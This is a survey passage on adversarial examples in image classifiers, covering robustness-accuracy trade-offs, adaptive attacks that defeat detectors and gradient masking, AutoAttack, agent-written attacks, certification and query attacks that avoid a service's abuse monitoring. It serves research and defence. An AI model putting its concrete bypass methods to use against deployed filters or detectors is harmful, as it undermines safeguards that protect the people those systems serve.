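### A distribution in which accuracy costs robustness

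Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data for which no classifier can do well on both measures. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature equals y with a probability of 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

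An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves the mean of each from 0.03y to −0.03y, and their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is either 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

This problem affects every classifier, not just the one that takes the average. In 5% of clean examples, the reliable feature contradicts the weak ones, and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore side with the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. After the attack, the conflict occurs in 95% of examples, and the reliable feature is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, because the attacked weak features look exactly like those of the other class. It still sides with the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is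 at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. If the reliable feature is right with probability p, the general bound is

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\times\,\text{clean error}.$$

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy. One that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More training data would not raise the 76% limit, because it applies even when the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly.

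Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not separable, since the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and normal noise has no upper limit. They are right, but their test would not have detected the problem. In a sample of 50,000 examples, even the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, while 2ε is only 0.12. The sample would pass the test easily, yet no classifier could be both accurate and robust on new examples. The distances between images therefore can't show whether photographs resemble this distribution.

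In their relabelling experiments, Ilyas and colleagues found faint patterns in photographs that help to predict the class, which suggests that photographs do contain weak features to some extent. Tsipras and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% as the L∞ budget rose to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On MNIST, it did not fall at a budget of 0.1. With few training images, adversarial training could even improve clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but it became a disadvantage as they added more images. This would be expected if ordinary networks need plenty of data to find the weak features.

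Other evidence points to the training methods. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images, so its stability carried over just partly to new images. Adding dropout to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output within the ball, raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. However, dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training.

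Both scores have improved since then. On CIFAR-10, the top model on RobustBench in April 2026 scored about 6 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network in clean accuracy and about 28 points higher in robust accuracy. Much of the early trade-off was therefore avoidable. A smaller trade-off may remain, because an undefended network with the same design and training data might have scored even higher on clean images.

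### Concentration of measure

Another argument starts from the few errors that even a good classifier makes. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, in 500 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.3. A perfect and stable classifier exists for this task, since a boundary at radius 1.15 is 0.15 away from every point on either sphere.

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a network trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet searching along the inner sphere turned up misclassified points at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. The inner sphere has radius 1, and two random points on a sphere of that size are typically about 1.41 apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes.

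The explanation is that a typical point on a sphere with many dimensions is close to an error even when errors are rare. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so with n dimensions each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size. For n = 500, that is 0.045. Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and that these errors form a cap, the set of points whose first coordinate exceeds some threshold. The first coordinate is approximately normal, and 1% of normal values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. A typical point has a first coordinate close to zero, so it is only about 0.10 from an error. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at 0.98, and a point whose first coordinate is zero is 1.27 away from it.

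Spreading the errors differently would not help. An isoperimetric theorem from 1977 implies that a cap keeps errors as far away as possible, on average, for a given error rate. If the error rate is μ, the average distance to an error is therefore at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With one error in a million, the distance is still only 0.21, so a classifier with 10,000 times fewer errors is only twice as robust. This effect is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of nearly all points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any region that is not extremely small.

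Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the networks' errors were about as far from a typical point as this limit allows. Making the networks much more robust would therefore require removing nearly all their errors, because no other arrangement of the same number of errors would put them much farther away.

A classifier can be both accurate and stable on the spheres. A network whose design suited the task learned a perfect boundary from unlimited fresh data. When trained on a million points, the same network made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes and it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* gives another method that classifies points on the spheres almost perfectly under attack.

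### Why the sphere results do not carry over to images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They considered a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. A random image from this class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance of ε from a different label, with a probability of at least

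$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here U is the highest density of the class relative to that of images whose pixels are independent random numbers. If the class consists of such images, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is small in this space, whose longest diagonal is 55 for CIFAR-10-sized images.

But natural images are far more concentrated than random ones. If a class used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values and was otherwise random, U would be 2 to the power of 3,072. The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, far above the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

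The theorem is even weaker for L∞ attacks. For example, a classifier could label an image by checking whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could change the label of only about 6% of random images.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the limits on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors by cutting across the direction in which digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3, so it could have been about five times as robust without making fewer errors, in contrast to the result on the spheres. Cutting across a direction in which digits hardly vary gave a set that contained only 0.01% of the images but was 0.084 away from a digit on average, similar to the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described.

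Shafahi and colleagues also confirmed a suggestion from Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, that the number of pixels does not by itself determine how easily a classifier can be fooled. They proved that if each pixel of a digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the L2 perturbation guaranteed to fool every classifier grows by a factor of b. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of photographs, which makes U smaller. They may be right, but nobody knows U for photographs, so the limit on robustness for them can't be calculated.

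*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random. This suggests that these networks are vulnerable before training, but does not rule out that training can remove the vulnerability.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

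Researchers can apply the same geometry to real images by adding random noise, because they know the noise's distribution exactly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts with a classifier whose boundary is flat. If each value of an image receives normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label, and this part also has a standard deviation of 0.1. If 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.23, from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. A 1% error rate under random changes of length 5.54 therefore implies that there is an error at less than a twentieth of that distance.

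Networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD could find. The prediction was roughly right for most images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It was furthest off for an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were somewhat further away than predicted.

In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The predicted distance to an error was 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the noise test can miss much closer errors with other labels.

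For noisy images, one guarantee holds whatever the shape of the boundary. If a model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the copies are within 0.23 of an error. Raising this limit to 0.5 would require an error rate in noise of about 3 in 10 million. The guarantee does not cover the original image, for which Ford and colleagues have only the measured agreement.

This gives researchers an easy check on new defences. A defence that moves the decision boundary away from the inputs should also reduce errors in noise, whereas one that only hides the gradient should not. It also helps explain adversarial examples in image models, since a model that still makes mistakes in noise should have errors close to the original images.

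### How much data a stable classifier needs

The proofs for and against stable classifiers concern different data, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the classes are separable, a classifier that is both accurate and stable exists. The concentric spheres are separable, and concentration of measure limits only classifiers that make some errors on them, so a perfect classifier can still be stable. Two results rule out a classifier that is both accurate and stable, but on data that are not ε-separable at the perturbation size considered. In the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap. In the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, the classes can be spread so widely that, for almost every image in at least one class, even a classifier with no errors on unmodified images gives a different label to some nearby image. Even where an accurate and stable classifier exists, training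 has to find it from a limited number of examples.

In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described a simple classification problem in which L∞ robustness takes more examples than accuracy alone. In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro studied the question for general families of classifiers, measuring the richness of a family by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, the number of examples required grows in proportion to d. For robust learning, the best upper bound on that number at the time grew exponentially with d in the worst case.

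Two papers closed this gap by proving that the number also grows in proportion to d for robust learning: *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026). The second paper also covers the case in which no classifier in the family is perfect. The results hold for any set of permitted perturbations, not just norm balls.

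Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data, making each one withstand every permitted perturbation of its own training examples, and then take a majority vote. A single classifier trained this way may have an error somewhere in the ball around almost every new example, even with plenty of data. But classifiers trained on different samples tend to have errors in different places. To defeat the vote, the attacker has to find one perturbation that fools at least half the classifiers, and the proofs show that this is rarely possible.

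These results are consistent with Schmidt's because they concern only worst cases. The hardest distribution for robust learning requires as many examples, up to a constant factor, as the hardest one for ordinary learning. On a particular easy distribution, ordinary learning may need far fewer examples than in its worst case, even though robust learning does not. The guarantees also have little bearing on current image models, because the VC dimension of a large network usually exceeds the number of training images. Their practical value is as a reason to try combining several robust models rather than training a single one for longer.

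*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends an earlier theorem about smooth functions to classifiers and concludes that a stable classifier needs more parameters than fitting the data requires. Having too few parameters could be one reason why existing networks are not as accurate and stable as separability allows.

A defender could require the classifier to be right on most of the ball rather than all of it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which this requires no more data than ordinary learning, although full robustness requires more. The weaker goal is reasonable for random disturbances, but it gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the remaining errors.

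*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) considers two classes and allows boundaries of any shape. It proves that the distance between the boundary of a robust classifier and that of the most accurate one is at most a constant multiple of √ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. If the most accurate boundary is regular enough, the distance is at most a constant multiple of ε. The two boundaries therefore nearly coincide when the budget is small enough. The result bounds the distance between boundaries, not the share of correct answers, and it does not establish that a budget of 8/255 is small enough for photographs.

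In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In their data, one patch contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain only noise. If the signal is strong and the perturbation budget is moderate relative to it, adversarial training achieves low error on both clean and attacked images. Unlike the faint patterns in the data of Tsipras and colleagues, the noise patches carry no information about the class, so a robust network loses nothing by ignoring them. Whether robustness reduces accuracy on photographs therefore depends on how much information about the class their faint patterns add to that in the robust ones.

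### How much computation it takes

Even with enough data, finding a stable classifier may take too long. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed a learning problem in which it is easy to compute an accurate classifier but not one that is also robust. Computing the exact robust accuracy of a trained model is NP-hard.

The voting methods can also require a lot of computation. Montasser proved that some families with VC dimension d require at least 2^(d+1) − 1 rounds of robust training, which is about two million for d = 20. With fewer rounds, a learner that relies on such training can fail no matter how many examples it has. Many natural families need far fewer rounds. For linear classifiers, a number proportional to d is enough. But each round must find a classifier with the fewest possible robust errors on its training examples, and adversarial training of a neural network only approximates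 this.

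## Experiments on what the attacker knows

Experiments can count only the errors that a particular attacker finds, so researchers have to state what the attacker knows. Proofs that stable classifiers exist can leave this out, because if a classifier has no errors inside the ball, no attacker can find one there.

In the standard game, the attacker moves last and knows the weights, the defence and the training data. The attacker also has enough computing power for thousands of gradient steps per image. An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence.

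### Why researchers assume full knowledge

Carlini and colleagues justify the assumption that the attacker knows the defense by Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The rule allows some secrets, such as encryption keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace a leaked secret and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by comparing the output with the expected one.

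Strictly speaking, Kerckhoffs' principle allows the defender to keep the weights secret, since they could serve as the key. But they would make a poor key because replacing them means retraining the model. The new model would also probably share many of the old one's errors, since adversarial examples transfer between models.

A better argument for testing with full knowledge is that it covers every weaker attacker, since an attacker who knows more can do anything that one who knows less can. Deliberately searching for failures is also useful when there is no attacker. If a system fails in one of every billion random conditions, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search may find it quickly.

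The main objection to assuming full knowledge is that few real attackers have it. Someone trying to get a picture past a content filter may learn only whether the filter blocked it, and a defence that fails against a fully informed attacker might still stop that person. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence for one particular spam filter, whose attackers can't see the model, needs a different kind of test. But between 2017 and 2020, three sets of experiments showed that weaker tests had badly misled the designers of defences.

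### Detectors and attackers who know about them

By 2017 many researchers had turned from classifying perturbed images correctly to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but had neither its weights nor the exact training data.

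All ten detectors failed against an attacker with full knowledge of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than claimed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use.

One of the detectors was a second network trained to tell clean images from perturbed ones. On MNIST, it caught 98% of the adversarial examples made to fool the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for "adversarial". The eleventh output had the highest score whenever the detector flagged an image, so an ordinary attack that aimed for a wrong digit also had to evade the detector. The attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

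The designers had typically tested their detectors on attacks that were not designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner had included an attacker unaware of the detector only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker. They later regretted not saying so explicitly, and asked others not to cite the paper to justify such tests.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking hides the gradient that is useful to an attacker but doesn't remove the model's errors. It occurred by accident in the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, and by 2018 it was common among published defences.

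In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper for each defence claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge but gave no proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

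They found three kinds of masking and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful slope. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, a tiny change usually has no effect, and the gradient is zero. The attacker applies the rounding as usual but computes the slopes as if that step left the image unchanged. The slopes are slightly wrong but good enough, because the rounded image is close to the original.
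- Some defences transform the image at random, so a gradient computed once is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations.
- Some defences clean the image in a long loop, and the slopes shrink to nothing or explode as they pass back through it. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and so avoids computing slopes through it.

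Gradient masking is often easy to suspect, because a stronger attacker should never do worse than a weaker one. Warning signs include an attack without gradients beating one that uses them, a single step beating many small ones, and random guessing finding errors that PGD misses. Another is a larger budget that doesn't help the attacker. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero.

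Researchers still use these checks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with a gradient-free attack, which nudges the image in random directions and estimates the slope from the resulting scores. PGD was stronger on every type of model but one, which the paper therefore lists as a case of masking. For the other models, the result is only weak evidence against masking, because the gradient-free attack used just 16 or 32 samples per estimate and could have lost to PGD even if PGD was also missing many errors.

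### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

Designers of defences responded to these results by testing adaptive attacks. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline model without the defence.

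A common fault was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to give the attack the wrong objective. For example, an attack might maximise the sum of the classification loss and a score for evading a detector. The highest total may belong to an image that evades the detector easily because the classifier still labels it correctly. Even a perfect search would then return that image and miss the adversarial examples that exist.

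Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. Against several detectors, they perturbed the input until the network's internal activity matched that of a clean image from another class, which left detectors that inspect this activity little evidence of an attack. One of the thirteen defences was designed to mask gradients, although Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown two years earlier how to get around masking. This defence keeps only the largest values in each layer, so the loss changes abruptly when the input changes slightly.

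Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different ideas, so their 13-out-of-13 result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail. They also allowed that some of the ideas might help in another form. But they concluded that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### Automating the attacker

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in the same year. It automatically runs three gradient attacks and Square Attack, which uses no gradients but changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses AutoAttack partly because including an attack without gradients makes it less likely that gradient masking inflates the result. AutoAttack also has no settings for a defender to get wrong. Khan,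 Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, recount its first large trial, on 49 published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, with a drop of more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight.

RobustBench uses a fixed set of attacks, which can't adapt to each defence, so it restricts which models can enter to keep out defences that only disable gradient attacks.

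A fixed test, however, lets the defender move after the attacker. Everyone knows what AutoAttack will do, so a defender can adjust a model until it scores well. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) froze the weights of the best CIFAR-10 model and added a step before each activation function that replaces every value close to its average with the average. They chose how close a value had to be by searching for the highest robustness that left clean accuracy nearly unchanged. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%.

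Amini and colleagues add the new step only after training because its gradient is zero for every value inside the band. RobustBench lists their model at 73.10% robust accuracy under a stronger attack, slightly below the model they started from, so the whole gain may have come from gradient masking.

Others object to the single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the accuracy of 30 robust models at many budgets. When they varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. They also built larger sets of attacks, which matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 new models under L∞ and on 12 of 13 under L2, but the margins were small. On their scale, 100% means matching the best result of every attack in their pool, and AutoAttack scored above 98% on every model under L∞. That supports AutoAttack as a general-purpose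 test, but the pool contained no attacks tailored to individual defences.

AI agents could produce tailored attacks automatically. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can produce images that defeat a defence, given its description and code. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course, in which similar defences are rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent that did best on the real code defeated 21% of those implementations and 54% of the course versions. Another agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defeated 13% and 75%.

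The gap suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. People struggled with it too. Carlini and colleagues spent a few hours on each of 211 papers with suitable code and could run the defences from only 46. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defence did not help much.

These results are from March 2025. AI agents have since become far better at long programming tasks, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Even 21% is enough to qualify the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. If agents become reliable at writing these attacks, a leaderboard could test every entry with an attack written for it.

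### The best scores and what they cost

Bunzel compared the leaderboard's entries in July 2026 with the best ordinary models. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The robust models in all three rows come from Amini and colleagues.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy of the same model | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
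| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The first figure is too high, given the stronger attack. Wu and colleagues' model reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, so the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in late 2026 is about 74 or 75%. On ImageNet, Amini and colleagues started from a model with 59.56% robust accuracy, and their added step may have inflated the result there as well. A cautious estimate for ImageNet is 60 to 62%.

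An attack within the budget therefore lowers the best models' accuracy on these two datasets by 17 or 18 points, in addition to their loss in clean accuracy. Part of that loss comes from comparing models of different designs. The robust models on the leaderboard average 7.6 points lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

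Progress has slowed. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. It has risen by only three or four points since. They also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the 73.71% model on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 300 million synthetic ones from a generative model. Each training step included a ten-step attack, so it took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. The whole run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

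Bartoldson and colleagues trained many smaller models, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation researchers used. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. They attribute the ceiling largely to attacked images that no longer show their labelled class. The estimate of computation is very uncertain because it extends the curves to about a billion times the computation of their largest run, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. Still, it makes it implausible that scaling up current methods alone will close the gap.

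### Certificates

A certificate does not depend on any particular attack, so it holds whatever the attacker knows and however long the attacker searches. Mangal and colleagues see certificates as the way to end the cycle in which a new attack breaks each new defence.

The most direct method is to check the whole ball exactly. Many networks are built from units that are either off or pass their input on unchanged. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But if 100 units could be on or off within the ball, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Some methods rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, and exact checking doesn't scale to modern networks. Practical certification methods are therefore incomplete, meaning that they may fail to certify a stable prediction, although they never certify an unstable one.

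Randomised smoothing is the vote among noisy copies that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined with a diffusion model. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and one label would win at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. The worst case is a flat boundary, as in the noise calculation by Ford and colleagues. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, such a boundary is one standard deviation away, so R is 0.5.

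The defender has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, p could be slightly below 1, so the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. More noise extends the radius but makes the copies harder to classify. The method is so slow that researchers usually test it on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

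The other main approach limits how much the network can magnify a change to its input. The largest possible magnification is called the Lipschitz constant, L. If the top score leads the runner-up by m, and a perturbation of length r can change each score by at most Lr, the prediction is safe for

$$r<\frac{m}{2L}.$$

Multiplying the layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet gives an L of about 790,000. A lead of 10 would guarantee a radius of only 0.000006. Designers therefore have to keep L small during training, which Mangal and colleagues consider the most promising route to certified models. They argue that a small L need not reduce accuracy if the classes are well separated, although training still has to find a model with both. A small L is not enough, since a classifier that gives every image the same scores has an L of zero.

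Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so a proof of robustness has to use an upper bound. Khan and colleagues trained networks to keep L small by checking random points around the training images. Their best model had about 53% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.2, while the accuracy of the unconstrained models collapsed. Because random checks can miss violations, Khan and colleagues describe this robustness as measured rather than certified.

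Certified accuracies are hard to compare when they use different distances or budgets. The 71% that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified on ImageNet in 2022 is for an L2 budget of 0.5, while the 62.12% in the table is for an L∞ budget of four brightness steps. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only a third of a step within that L2 budget. Other certificates measure the distance between images using a neural network's features. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier of this kind by Voráček and Hein, with 80.3% clean and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

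Researchers normally use certificates in testing, where they count the images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies. A deployed system can also try to certify its prediction on each new input and decline to answer when it can't. This prevents it from giving answers that a perturbation within the norm ball could change, but it can still certify a wrong answer.

Certificates have not replaced adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) concluded that no defence combined provable guarantees with scalability and robustness to the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

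### Substitute models and queries

An attacker without the weights can attack a substitute model and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the original, as Biggio and colleagues did with their PDF detectors. Carlini and Wagner's third attacker trained the substitute in the same way as the original, on a separate dataset of similar size and quality. This attacker has less than full knowledge but still needs to know the defender's training method and have about as much data.

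The attacker can instead query the real system. If it returns scores, the attacker can change one value of the image at a time and measure how the scores change. Estimating one full gradient this way for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, one for the unchanged image and one for each of its 3,072 values. Changing many values at once in random directions gives a rougher estimate with far fewer queries. If the system returns only a label, the attacker has to find a point near the decision boundary and test points around it to estimate the boundary's orientation.

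Researchers usually count an attack's queries, which gives every query the same weight. This makes sense in a laboratory but not against a service that monitors for abuse. Close to a nearly flat boundary, about half of small random changes land on the blocked side, so an attack with 10,000 such queries would involve roughly 5,000 blocked uploads. A service might ignore thousands of harmless uploads but suspend an account after a handful of blocked ones. An attack that uses more queries but triggers fewer blocks could therefore be more dangerous.

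A substitute model avoids this problem, because the attacker can search in private and upload only the finished image. But the image may not transfer, and each failure is another blocked upload. Lowd and Meek's spammer sent the queries to a test account. How well a filter resists such an attacker depends partly on how easily the attacker can open new accounts, which robust accuracy does not measure.

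## Experiments on attacks outside the ball

Goodfellow had hoped that training a network against one kind of perturbation would also give it some protection against others, but by 2018 he thought this hadn't happened. Later experiments suggest that he was partly right. Training against perturbations in a norm ball protects against some very different changes, does nothing against others, and can make a network easier to fool.

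### Other norms

When Mądry's group challenged others to break their MNIST network, the rules limited each pixel to a change of 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. Their attack minimises a mixture of the L1 and L2 norms of the change, so it tends to change a few pixels a lot. They created the examples by attacking three undefended networks of the same design, then relied on them transferring to the defended network, whose weights they didn't use.

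At one setting, the attack fooled the defended network on 94.5% of 1,000 test digits, with an average L1 length of 34. PGD reached 99.9%, but only with changes of up to 0.8 per pixel and an average L1 length of 270. Sharma and Chen argued that their images looked much less distorted, but the examples they printed came from a gentler setting, with an L1 length of 19 and a success rate of 39.9%. At the stronger setting, some digits may have become ambiguous, because the closest 7 and 9 that Goodfellow found are only 19.9 apart. The safer estimate of the attack's success rate on clearly legible digits is therefore about 40%, which is still a serious failure of the defense.

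Training with a larger L∞ ball did not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a radius of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on clean digits. Exactly 11.35% of the images in the MNIST test set are 1s, so the network was probably classifying every image as a 1.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can be robust to both L∞ and L1 attacks. They used the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones. An L∞ attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can reverse all the weak features but not the reliable one. An L1 attacker needs a total change of only 2 to move the reliable feature from +1 to −1, but 600 to reverse all the weak ones.

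Suppose a classifier receives an input whose reliable feature is +1 and whose weak features lean towards −1. The input could be a +1 example after the L∞ attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack, and nothing in it distinguishes the two cases. Tramèr and Boneh showed that every classifier therefore has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

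The proof uses a constructed example that does not resemble photographs, so it shows only that a conflict between norms is possible. To measure the conflict in practice, Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. They counted an image as correct only if the network withstood both attacks. Training on L∞ attacks alone gave 16.4%, training on L1 attacks alone gave 53.1%, and training on whichever attack did more damage to each image gave 61.1%. Against the attack it was trained on, the L∞ network scored 71.0% and the L1 network scored 66.2%, so a joint score of 66.2% would have been possible if the norms did not conflict. The best joint score was about five points lower, a much smaller loss than in the constructed example.

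MNIST was harder. Networks trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together seemed robust until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that don't use gradients, which cut accuracy to about 50%. Like Mądry's MNIST network, the networks had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold, so the gradient for such a pixel is zero. An L1 attacker can push the pixel past the threshold, but the zero gradient doesn't show a gradient attack that this would help. Training against PGD was supposed to avoid this problem, called gradient masking, but had produced it here.

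Scores against several norms at once are still low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each input to a suitable mixture of expert networks, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the scores were 39.65% and 37.52%. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that their robustness averaged over several norms was 12.3 points lower than their L∞ score, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case. The L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. Zhang and colleagues also measured lower robust accuracy when they trained vision transformers against all three norms, although more data and a clearer signal still helped.

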